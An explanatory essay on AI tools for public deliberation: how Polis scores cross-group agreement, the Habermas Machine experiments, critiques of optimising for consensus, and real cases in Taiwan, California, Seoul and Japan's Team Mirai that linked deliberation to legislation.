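One compromise is for a separate office to check identities and give each person a single-use code. The committee would know that a comment came from a real resident, but not which one. The engineer would still have to trust that office, and some people in her position would not trust it.

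The committee could therefore accept comments without an identity check but leave them out of its counts. Staff can assess the argument that published reports would help attackers without knowing who made it. Before relying on a factual claim, such as that a company hid three accidents, the committee would need documents or another witness. Leaving unverified comments out of the counts removes most of the reward for sending 20,000 copies of the same argument. It does less against 20,000 different arguments, because staff would still have to decide which ones to read.

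## Mapping opinion and finding common ground among citizens

People who comment on a bill write to the committee, not to one another. In the invented consultation, the 4,100 people who think two days is too short never have to answer the three engineers who fear that published reports would help attackers. Two kinds of software are designed to help citizens engage with one another's views quickly. Opinion mapping groups participants by how they vote on one another's short statements, to show where the groups agree and differ. In AI mediation, an AI system drafts statements meant to express common ground, and participants rate and criticise them.

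### How Polis maps opinion

Polis, which dates from 2012, is an open-source web application for mapping opinion. Several governments have used it, most prominently Taiwan's. In *Polis* (2021), Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe how it works.

An organiser asks a question, such as how companies should report AI accidents, and may add a few opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also write statements for others to vote on, and the organiser can remove any that are abusive or off topic.

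Few participants vote on everything, so Polis picks the next statement in a weighted lottery:

weight = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated chances that a participant will agree or pass, and N is the number of votes so far. E is higher for statements that do more to show where a voter belongs on the map. The last factor is 9 for a new statement and 2 after 15 votes. Because of the square, a new statement is about 20 times as likely to be shown as one with 15 votes, other things being equal. Participants therefore see a rare objection early, whereas a list of common topics might never include it. They soon see it less often if the first people to see it disagree, even if those people are wrong.

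The votes form a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. A tiny invented one might look like this:

| | "Publish every report at once" | "Two days is too short" | "Fine repeat offenders more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | not seen |
| Chen | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dina | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Polis fills in Ben's missing vote with the average of the other votes in that column, which is 0. In practice, it would drop all four people because it excludes anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.

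With 200 statements, each person's votes are a point in a 200-dimensional space. Polis flattens this space into a map using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which the votes differ most. Ana and Ben land close together, far from Chen and Dina. The filled-in averages pull people who voted on few statements towards the centre, so Polis multiplies their distance from it by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 50 of 200 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without this correction.

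Polis then groups people who are close together on the map. It tries two, three, four and five groups and chooses the number that separates people best. The map changes only after a new number has been best four times in a row, because otherwise the groups would keep shifting as votes came in.

### Scoring agreement across groups

To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely the members of each group are to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates together:

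score = product over all groups of (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes an estimate of one half. They make little difference once a group has cast many votes.

Suppose Polis finds a group of 900 people and a group of 100, and everyone votes on two statements. Statement A has 60% support in both groups. Statement B has 95% support in the large group and 20% in the small one.

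| | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 540 agree | 60 agree | 60% | 541/902 × 61/102 = 0.36 |
| Statement B | 855 agree | 20 agree | 87.5% | 856/902 × 21/102 = 0.20 |

B easily wins the pooled vote, but A has the higher score. With two groups, the score is roughly the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, would both agree. If the small group is hospital staff who would have to write the accident reports, a committee would want to know that 80 of them don't support B. It might still adopt B, since 400 people don't support A. The score helps find statements with support in several groups, but it is a poor rule for deciding between them.

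The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, acknowledges in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score can vary a lot with how the software draws the groups. Suppose the 900 people in the example split into three groups of 300 because they disagree about other statements, while support for A and B stays at 60% and 95% in each. A's score falls to 0.13 and B's to 0.17, so B now comes first on the same votes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the lowest level of support in any group. That would be 60% for A and 20% for B with or without the split, so it seems the safer figure to show a committee alongside the score.

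Both measures let a small group block a statement. This is partly intentional, because the measures exist to protect minorities from being outvoted, but organised campaigns can exploit it. If 30 people coordinated their votes closely enough to appear as a third group, and all of them rejected A, its score would fall from 0.36 to 0.01. Polis therefore needs identity checks as much as a public consultation does, and its group sizes are no better a guide to public opinion than comment counts.

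### Votes without replies

Polis limits statements to 140 characters and doesn't allow replies. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that this redefines consensus as a pattern that software finds in people's votes, rather than something people reach by talking. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam that tried Polis once and gave it up. Polis had reported consensus among statements that he said had "no substantive connections" with one another.

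His complaint follows from the method, since the calculations use only the votes, not the wording of the statements. "Publish every report" and "Small firms deserve respect" could both score highly without together forming a policy. Connor concludes that the platform produces "illusions of consensus". Her evidence is mostly press coverage and public remarks by Polis's developers, plus this one association, so it shows little about what participants learn from voting. She gives better reasons to be wary of the word "consensus" than to object to the software.

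Voting on short statements involves little deliberation, and Small and colleagues describe the result as a map for later stages of a process. A citizens' assembly could use this map to spend its first day on the publication of reports, where the groups differ, instead of on fines, where they agree. Polis would then help the assembly choose its topics faster. But an organiser who sent the top-scoring statements straight to a minister as the public's verdict would bypass the discussion.

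### How the Habermas Machine works

In AI mediation, participants write and criticise arguments as well as vote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the best-known system, the Habermas Machine, at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose theory of democracy centres on free discussion among equals. The system works like a mediator who meets each person privately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept.

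Suppose Ana, Ben, Chen, Dina and Emil discuss whether the regulator should publish reports of AI accidents. Each has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, with reasons. An LLM reads all five and drafts perhaps 32 candidate statements.

A second model, the personalised reward model, uses what each person wrote to predict how they would rank the candidates. The table shows invented predictions for three of the candidates.

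| Predicted rank | Ana and Ben | Chen | Dina and Emil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish at once | Publish after the fault is fixed | Keep reports confidential |
| 2 | Publish after the fault is fixed | Publish at once | Publish after the fault is fixed |
| 3 | Keep reports confidential | Keep reports confidential | Publish at once |

The system then holds a simulated election. "Publish after the fault is fixed" beats "Publish at once" by three to two, because Chen, Dina and Emil prefer it. It also beats "Keep reports confidential" by three to two, so it wins, although only Chen ranks it first. The voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the draft that beats every other draft in head-to-head comparisons, if there is one. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters because an LLM tends to produce many of them.

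The rule does not protect minorities by itself. If Chen preferred to publish at once, the statement supporting that would beat each of the others by three to two, however strongly Dina and Emil objected. They can raise their objections in the next stage. The participants rank several of the best drafts, and each person writes a private critique of the winner. Dina might object that even a fixed fault can reveal how a hospital's systems work. The LLM uses the critiques to write revised statements, the group ranks those, and everyone then chooses between the winning first version and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

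The predicted rankings only determine which drafts people see, and people still cast their own votes. They would have much more influence if AI agents deliberated on people's behalf.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran a series of experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. Most took part through an online research platform. The questions included whether to lower the voting age to 16.

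#### Human and AI mediators

In one experiment, 439 people formed 75 groups, each with one person acting as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

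The AI modestly outperformed amateur mediators, but a professional might have done better, and neither side got to revise its statement after hearing critiques. A separate panel of 155 people rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but its ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summed up the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The AI had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

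Critiques improved the AI's statements. Across three larger sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first version between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether people just liked whatever they had recently worked on, the researchers had the AI write some of the later statements without the critiques. Participants still preferred the ones that used the critiques.

#### Division within groups

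Tessler and colleagues measured how divided a group was on a question by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, one that splits four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation, as it would if one group in five moved from three–two to four–one and the others did not change. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

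People in a further 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their scores did not change, so reading other people's views was not enough to produce the effect. The comparison doesn't show that the machine works better than conversation, because these people never talked to one another either. The AI may not be essential to the effect, since groups converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. This suggests that the procedure matters more than who writes the text. The result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it is encouraging for a parliament that has trained mediators and no approved AI tool.

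Participants said their view had stayed the same on 60% of occasions and had moved closer to the group's on 30%.

The measure also misses some changes. If Ana and Dina persuade each other and swap sides, a three–two split stays three–two. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), changes of opinion in deliberation are linked to people's selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments, and standard measures of polarisation may miss how opinions reorganise as a result. A fall in division is weak evidence that people have weighed each other's reasons.

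#### Minority views

About 77% of the discussions in the main experiments began with some disagreement. To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place every text on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They then worked out how much weight each statement gave to the minority:

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

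Minorities made up 29% of participants on average, and the first statements gave them a matching weight of 0.29. The revised statements gave them 0.36, so the critiques evidently moved the text towards the minority. On a scale where the majority stands at 1 and the minority at −1, the text moved from 0.42 to 0.28.

The participants themselves moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because they had seen more statements supporting it, so members of the minority may have been persuaded, or they may have conceded once the text acknowledged their objection. The data cannot separate these two explanations.

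The weight measures only how far a statement leans to one side. Dina's side could get its full 0.36 from a sentence about "legitimate concerns" that leaves out her point about hospital systems. Someone would have to compare the statement with her critique to catch the omission.

#### The virtual citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues held a virtual citizens' assembly for 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such events, chose them to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. The assembly met for three weekly one-hour sessions and considered three questions in each. As in the earlier experiments, participants worked in small groups and became less divided.

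Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this for five of the questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
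| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The first two changes were clear and the other three less certain. Views on Brexit did not change. Four of the five changes favour positions that many people would call left-wing, which raises the question of whether the model nudged people. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of a group's statements and the direction in which its members' views moved. That is reassuring, but a test of this size could have missed a modest bias. A legislature that used such a system would have to repeat the check with its own model and questions.

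### What the experiments did not test

Unlike an ordinary citizens' assembly, this one had no stage in which members questioned experts. Nobody checked the facts either, so a group that wrongly believed prisons were half empty could have agreed on a statement based on that belief. On the accident bill, a group without the three engineers would probably never have learned that early publication helps attackers.

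Participants didn't have to bargain. Ana could endorse a balanced statement on publishing reports without giving up anything, whereas parties in a legislature trade a longer deadline for a wider definition and then have to defend the trade to their voters. The statements also were not binding. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), lists as an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

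There is some reason to doubt it. Critiques move the text towards the minority, so anyone who understands the system has an incentive to exaggerate. Emil might accept publication after a delay but write that he opposes it in all circumstances, to move the statement towards confidentiality. Few people would bother to do this in an experiment with nothing at stake, but if a law depended on the result, companies and campaign groups would probably coach their supporters to do it.

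The researchers measured opinions immediately after the discussions, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. Fifteen minutes gave participants little time to reconsider. A better trial would ask participants the same questions again after three months. It could also give half the groups expert evidence, and tell some of them that a local council had promised to act on their statement.

### Participation, quality and equality

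The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic reforms face a trilemma. They aim for wide participation, thoughtful deliberation and political equality, but a method that achieves two usually falls short on the third. The first three rows of the table follow the account of this trilemma in the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, and the last two apply his argument to the tools in this section.

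| Method | Participation | Quality of deliberation | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale vote | Everyone can take part | Voters need not discuss anything | One vote each |
| Online forum | Open to anyone | People can exchange reasons | Organised interests can dominate |
| Deliberative poll | A few hundred people | Briefings and moderated discussion | Random selection and an equal voice |
| Polis | Thousands can take part | Reading and voting, with no replies | Equal votes, but keen users cast more of them |
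| Habermas Machine | Groups of up to five in the tests | Written reasons and critiques, with no conversation | Each ranking counts equally |

Public deliberation can also take too long for a legislature that needs to act quickly. The paper opens with the American system for allocating donor kidneys, which doctors, patients and advocates redesigned together after many rounds of consultation. The new system was fairer and widely praised, but the redesign took 20 years.

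Tessler and colleagues think AI mediation could ease the trilemma by making careful discussion practical for very large groups. An LLM can now read thousands of opinions at once and draft a statement from them. But no person could easily check that statement against a thousand opinions, some of which the model might have invented. Tessler and colleagues therefore propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then seek common ground within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the text at every level.

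Combining statements in stages can lose rare arguments. If only one table hears from a security engineer, her objection has to be included in the table's statement, then the cluster's, then the final one. Even if each stage had a 50% chance of keeping it, it would reach the final statement only one time in eight. Organisers could let any table attach an objection that goes to the final stage unchanged, much as a committee can publish a minority report.

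Equality also depends on the reward model predicting everyone's rankings about equally well. If it predicts a lawyer's rankings well and a recent immigrant's badly, the immigrant's vote in the simulated election goes partly to drafts she dislikes. The 2026 paper points out that LLMs may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or other languages, and suggests letting people see and correct their predicted rankings. This would be a useful safeguard, though it takes time and favours people who are comfortable reviewing rankings in this way.

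AI could also help people who are now shut out by official language to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes an EU-funded project that builds tools to simplify texts for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that between 92% and 96% of the sentences in the European Parliament and United Nations documents it assessed needed simplifying. However, Sharoff also reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly that uses AI could therefore attract some people who find committee documents unreadable but lose others who distrust AI. If the sceptics also tend to oppose the bill under discussion, their absence would make agreement look wider than it is.

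### The objection to optimising for agreement

Some philosophers and political theorists object to the machine's goal of consensus as well as to its performance. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises the argument as saying that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in how they communicate.

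In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández reads Habermas as saying that people who deliberate must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their will, but that this doesn't mean they should reach it. Habermas calls consensus unattainable, and values public argument because it tests claims and leaves every decision open to challenge. The machine, by contrast, fails if it doesn't produce an agreed text.

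Palomo Hernández also objects that people participate too little. Each person writes twice and evaluates twice, always alone. Ana never has to defend her opinion to Dina, and Dina can't ask her what she means. He concludes that the system takes people's preferences as given and tries to satisfy them, when the purpose of deliberation is to let people work out what their preferences should be.

In the case of the accident bill, a group might warmly endorse the statement "The public should learn about serious accidents in a way that respects confidentiality", even though Ana reads it as a promise to publish and Dina reads it as a promise to protect hospitals. A legislative committee that received this statement would still not know whether to name the companies. It would learn more from "We agree that the regulator needs every report, but we disagree about naming the companies", even if fewer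 people liked it.

Common ground can include a clear account of a disagreement. Tessler and colleagues (2026) use the term for whatever people accept for the purposes of a discussion, even if they don't deeply believe it. An AI mediator could therefore write that a group agrees on one point and differs on another, and leave the rest to a vote or a negotiation. They also insist that the mediator's statements are proposals which people can criticise and reject. Legislators eventually have to vote on some text, and it is better if they know beforehand which parts are in dispute.

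The experiments support this reply up to a point. Views on Brexit stayed where they were, so the procedure did not force agreement on everyone. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Nor does vagueness seem to have been the secret of the machine's success, according to the study by Dong and colleagues. They measured how far simulated readers disagreed about what a statement would allow in particular cases:

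ambiguity in one case = 4 × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the average judgement, from 0 to 1, that the statement allows the case. If readers split evenly, the ambiguity is 1, and if 90% say yes, it is 0.36. The final score averages this over many cases. In four Polis discussions, one from Taiwan and three from Austria, more ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across groups. In the Habermas Machine data, more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ratings, while the number of people who disagreed barely changed.

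These are correlations, and the readers were LLMs playing invented people. In the one test against human readers, LLM and human scores correlated at only 0.48. The study still counts against the common suspicion that such systems succeed by being vague. It doesn't show what would happen with a thousand participants. Tessler and colleagues worry that at that scale, aiming for endorsement could produce short, bland statements.

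The reply is weaker on the system's design. However broadly its makers define common ground, they trained the system to write statements that people endorse, with no separate reward for stating a disagreement accurately. Zaghouani proposes an objective that would reward each draft for endorsement, for covering the main clusters of opinion and for representing minorities, and penalize it for erasing important critiques. Each draft would also have to include a line naming the unresolved conflict. Participants could trace each clause to the contributions behind it, challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and veto the result.

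Suppose the confidentiality statement scores 0.8 for endorsement and 0.6 for erasure, while the statement that names the disagreement scores 0.7 and 0.1. The first ranks higher on endorsement alone. If the statements are otherwise equal, subtracting half the erasure score from the endorsement score puts the second ahead, by 0.65 to 0.5. Zaghouani wants participants' representatives to help set the weights for endorsement and erasure before the discussion starts. The proposal is a design without test results, but a parliament could try its simplest part now by requiring every AI-drafted statement to include what the group still disputes.

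Addressing the complaint that people never talk to one another would take a different design, in which AI supports a conversation instead of replacing it. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post on the Habermas Machine, calls for AI that strengthens the human and relational side of democratic participation. In an early example, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested a chat assistant in divisive online conversations. The assistant suggested ways to word a message, which the writer could accept, change or ignore. The writers' partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but nobody's position on the policy changed. Ana and Dina might well prefer this assistant, even though it did not reduce division by the Habermas Machine's measure.

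## Connecting public deliberation to decisions in a legislature

Even if Ana and Dina agree on how to publish accident reports, or at least treat each other more kindly, the law won't change until a legislature acts. Whether it acts depends largely on what organisers decide before the discussion starts: who sets the question, who is invited, when the legislature receives the result, and what it must do with the result.

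### Question, invitation, timing and response

Whoever sets the question for a public deliberation also limits the answers it can produce. If a ministry asks citizens how quickly companies should report AI accidents, the citizens may give good advice on deadlines but never discuss whether companies should compensate the victims. The opposition can also easily dismiss the answer if the government alone chose the question, so it would be better for a committee to agree on the wording across parties.

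An open website can collect thousands of contributions in a week, but only from people who heard about it and cared enough to write. Choosing residents by lot takes longer because organisers have to send invitations, wait for replies and balance the group by traits such as age and region, but legislators can be more confident that an organised campaign did not write the recommendations.

Members need the results of public deliberation while they can still use them. In the invented time budget for the accident bill, notice periods take up 50 days, and a public process that fits inside them does not delay the bill. It should finish before the committee votes on amendments, since acting on a report a week later would mean reopening deals the parties have already made. Two weeks may be enough for the discussion itself. *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance* (Sarabi,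 2025) describes an OpenAI-funded project in which a representative sample of 1,500 Americans wrote guidelines in three rounds on how AI systems should handle subjects such as medical advice, though the project did not have to convince a legislature.

A legislature can promise to receive the results of a public deliberation, to answer them or to vote on them. If it only has to receive the report, members may never read it. If it has to answer, the responsible committee must publish, by a set date, which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. If it has to vote, members must also take a public position. For example, if an assembly recommended that the regulator delay publishing a report about a fault until companies have fixed it, the chamber would vote on an amendment requiring the delay, and members who opposed it would have to do so on the record.

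None of these duties requires the legislature to agree. A rule that automatically turned an assembly's recommendations into law would bypass the legislature, however carefully the citizens had deliberated. Votes take time in the chamber, so a legislature might promise to vote on the assembly's three main recommendations and answer the rest in writing.

### Taiwan

Volunteer programmers and a government minister set up vTaiwan in the mid-2010s to let the public discuss new rules for the digital economy. In its best-known case, people used Polis to vote on statements about the ride-hailing company Uber for about four weeks in the summer of 2015. The only AI involved was the statistics that Polis used to group the voters. Officials, taxi groups and Uber then discussed the results at a public meeting, and new taxi rules followed in 2016.

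vTaiwan's strength in that case was that the officials who would write the rules were in the room. But the government has no legal duty to respond, and ministries used vTaiwan much less after about 2018. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, praises it for letting participants watch the opinion groups form, though ways to audit such a process afterwards remain underdeveloped.

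In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry tried a different method on online fraud, mainly fake investment advertisements that used celebrities' faces. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and, from the people who volunteered, picked a group of about 450 that resembled the population. They met online for a day in March, in small video rooms where software moderated the discussion. The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill in May, and the legislature passed it in July. The law makes platforms verify who pays for an advertisement and can make them liable for victims' losses if they leave a fraudulent one up.

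This case went from public discussion to statute in under four months, the fastest of the cases here. The assembly was well timed because it met before the cabinet had settled the bill's text. But it is hard to say how much the assembly contributed. Opposition parties held a majority in the legislature and still passed the government's bill, which suggests that action against fraud was popular regardless of the assembly. The assembly may have mattered more for details such as platform liability, which the platforms had reason to resist.

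### Engaged California

Engaged California is a state programme that Governor Gavin Newsom announced in February 2025. Its managers in the state's Office of Data and Innovation planned to start with social media rules for young people. An unpaid adviser to the project says in Democracy Local's *Lessons of a Small, New Democracy Tool* that, weeks before the launch, the state changed the subject to recovery from the January fires in Los Angeles.

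#### The Los Angeles fires

Residents first wrote comments about what their communities needed. Specialists in policy and disaster relief then used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. Residents discussed and voted on the options, and the five with the most support became an action plan.

| Priority | Average support |
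|---|---|
| Bury power lines and make equipment safer | 92% |
| Improve water systems for firefighting | 87% |
| Strengthen emergency communications | 86% |
| Help people find financial support | 82% |
| Provide teams to help with building permits | 82% |

The state invited more than 3,000 residents, but the 19 options received 3,977 votes in total, an average of 209 each. The participants had also chosen to sign up, so the percentages don't measure opinion in the burnt areas.

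Few people would oppose any of the five priorities in principle. The option with the least support combined denser housing with faster permits. Politicians most need help with questions like this, where residents want opposing things. Burying power lines is expensive, and 92% support for it doesn't settle whether residents, taxpayers or the utilities should pay.

Participants knew their power would be limited. Engaged California's *What we heard* told them that reaching consensus "lets you inform what actions state or local officials take". Officials did publish a response to each priority, which is more than many consultations get. The county fire department made one of the more specific promises, to amend its fire code so that people could rebuild while water companies upgraded the pipes.

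However, some of the listed actions cannot have been responses to the vote. The state cites an executive order to speed up the burying of power lines, but Newsom signed it in March 2025, the month the process opened and months before residents voted on the options. If the state had separated new actions from existing ones, it would have been much easier to judge what the residents had changed. The process took about six months, from March to August, which is quick for public deliberation but slow for an emergency, when officials have to make many of the important decisions in the first few weeks.

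#### State employees

The second round, which began in July 2025, asked state employees how to make government more efficient. More than 1,450 took part and offered over 2,500 ideas, which the state grouped into 10 themes and 65 subthemes, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. Grouping makes the ideas easier to read, but officials still have to choose among 65 subthemes. The number of ideas that departments adopted would be a better measure of success.

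#### AI and work

The third round was the first to invite the whole state. From 7 May to 2 July 2026, Californians could describe how AI affected their work and suggest what the government should do, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The programme then moved to small online discussions with human facilitators. The state planned to choose participants by lottery from people who had expressed interest, aiming for a group that reflected the California workforce, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). A lottery among volunteers can balance a group by occupation or age, but it can't include people who never signed up. State leaders were to receive a final report in the fall.

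This round came with a stronger commitment than the others. In an executive order of 21 May, issued while the questionnaire was still open, the governor directed state departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable". Promising to act before knowing the results is a good way to show sincerity. But "practicable" leaves departments a lot of room to decline, and the order does not require legislators to do anything.

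#### The bill to make the programme permanent

Engaged California depended on Newsom, whose term ends in January 2027. In February 2026 Jacqui Irwin, a member of the State Assembly, introduced a bill to write the programme into law. The California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), an analysis for members, lists no opponents. The Assembly passed the bill 72–0 in May and approved the Senate's amendments 79–0 in August. Newsom signed it on 19 September, 213 days after Irwin introduced it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

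Legislators amended the bill to give themselves more control. The first version would have let the Office of Data and Innovation choose the topics and spend outside donations without annual approval, as the drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) show. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026), the leader of either chamber or the governor's Secretary of Government Operations can choose a topic. Outside organisations that donate may not help choose the topic or take part in the deliberation.

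A deliberation can go ahead if the legislature or another state body funds the programme, or if the governor has declared a state of emergency. The emergency condition could save weeks because nobody would have to wait for a budget vote.

The law requires much less once participants have made their recommendations. The office must report every year to the head of the legislature's joint budget committee on what participants recommended, whether this needs a change in the law, and whether anyone has carried out earlier recommendations and solved the problem. The legislature therefore receives the results but does not have to debate, answer or vote on them. A Speaker could choose a topic in March, get clear recommendations in June and let them lapse without giving a reason.

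The law also leaves the method open. It defines deliberation as a structured dialogue that produces recommendations. Democracy Local's *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California* quotes a supporter who says the definition is intentionally vague so that the programme can keep improving. That is sensible while the tools are changing every few months, but it would also let a future administration count an online questionnaire with a comment section as deliberation.

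### A district assembly in Seoul

Euiyoung Kim, a professor at Seoul National University and a member of South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, ran a citizens' assembly on climate policy with 50 randomly chosen residents of one Seoul district. His team also built a website where other citizens could send in opinions. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, AI helped people clarify what they wanted to say, showed which views many of them shared, found answers in news reports and summarised the comments for the assembly.

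The design gives the 50 members time to discuss the subject and reflect, and lets thousands of others raise points that no member would have thought of. A legislature could copy this fairly easily, because the AI only prepares reading material for people who then make up their own minds. The weak point is the summary, which can omit a rare but decisive objection, just as a committee's list of common topics can. The members should therefore also get a separate list of unusual comments.

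The foundation's account doesn't cover how long the assembly took or whether the district changed any policy, so the Seoul case is evidence about the assembly's design but not its influence on policy.

### Team Mirai

Team Mirai is a Japanese political party that the engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded in 2025. It brings public input into the legislature through its own elected members. It won one seat in the upper house in July 2025 and eleven in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote.

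A citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a policy proposal. The party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. If enough other citizens support the idea, it becomes an official proposal, which the party's legislators may introduce as a bill.

The confirmation step guards against the AI distorting what people mean. Suppose a nurse tells the chatbot that her hospital's diagnostic system missed a tumour and that her manager discouraged her from reporting it. The AI might write that hospitals need clearer reporting procedures. That is a reasonable policy, but she was complaining about pressure from managers and would want the law to protect staff who report. Only she can reliably spot the difference, and she can do it in a minute. The check is weaker once the party combines her case with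 a hundred others, unless the contributors also see the combined proposal.

The party takes no position of its own on divisive questions. It puts them to a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus. This keeps the AI out of disputes where people's interests conflict and software can't help much. But inaction also has consequences. If 70% of participants want AI companies to pay for accidents and 30% don't, a party that waits for consensus leaves the present law in place, as the 30% wanted. Its members also have to decide how to vote when another party introduces a bill on the subject.

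The Cooperative AI Foundation describes Team Mirai as turning conversations with AI into law, which somewhat overstates what the party can do. A member of Japan's lower house needs the support of at least 20 members to introduce a bill there, and more if the bill affects the budget, so Team Mirai's eleven members must first find allies. Many of the party's bills are small and uncontroversial, such as extending HPV vaccination to men or improving school support for children with learning disabilities. These bills suit the method well because an ordinary party may overlook them when no organised group is demanding them, and because the people affected know things about the problem that legislators don't.

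### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time | Participants | Role of AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | About four weeks of voting | Anyone | Statistical grouping of opinions | New taxi rules in 2016 |
| Taiwan on online fraud, 2024 | One day of discussion | About 450, by lot from volunteers | Moderated small groups | Anti-fraud law within four months |
| California on the fires, 2025 | About six months | Over 3,000 invited; about 209 votes per option | Helped turn comments into options | Action plan and published responses |
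| California on efficiency, from July 2025 | Not reported | Over 1,450 state employees | Not reported | List of 10 themes |
| California on AI and work, 2026 | Eight weeks of written input, then small groups | Any resident, then a lottery among volunteers | Turns input into policy recommendations | Departments told to use findings where practicable |
| Seoul district on climate | Not reported | 50 by lot, plus online comments | Clarified, sorted and summarised comments | Not reported |
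| Team Mirai, since 2025 | Continuous | Anyone | Interviews citizens and drafts proposals | Small bills from the party's legislators |

Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* is the source for the role of AI in California's third round. The table offers little evidence that more AI leads to more influence. vTaiwan used the least AI and still contributed to new rules, because the ministries took part and a decision was due. The two Taiwanese processes had the clearest results, and both dealt with a specific problem that the government already intended to act on.

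### Whether people want to take part

Organisers also have to persuade people to join. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), the German study mentioned earlier, surveyed 1,850 members of an online panel in February 2025. It used quotas for age, gender, region and education so that the sample resembled the adult population. The 1,850 do not include 97 people who failed attention checks.

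The experiment covered 12 tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as choosing topics, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each person read descriptions of six of these tasks, picked at random. In three of the descriptions, also picked at random, AI did the task, and in the other three human facilitators did. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated the quality of the process by responding to five statements, for example on whether it was fair and whether they trusted it.

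When AI did the task, willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34) and rated quality was 0.29 points lower (0.26 to 0.32). These effects are small compared with how much answers varied between people, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. Most people who would join a human-run assembly would probably join one that used some AI.

People differed widely around these averages. The penalty for willingness grew by 0.13 for each point above average that someone rated the risks of AI. Someone two points above average would have a penalty of about 0.56, while someone two points below would have almost none. The penalty was also smaller for people who saw more benefits in AI, used it more or attributed human qualities to it. Income and education did not predict willingness in general, though they may matter more when taking part means giving up a weekend.

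If an assembly on a bill about AI accidents uses an AI facilitator, the people who stay away could be the ones who worry most about accidents. Organisers already balance assemblies by age and region, and they could ask invited people about their attitude to AI and balance the group on that too. They could also offer the same assembly with a human facilitator.

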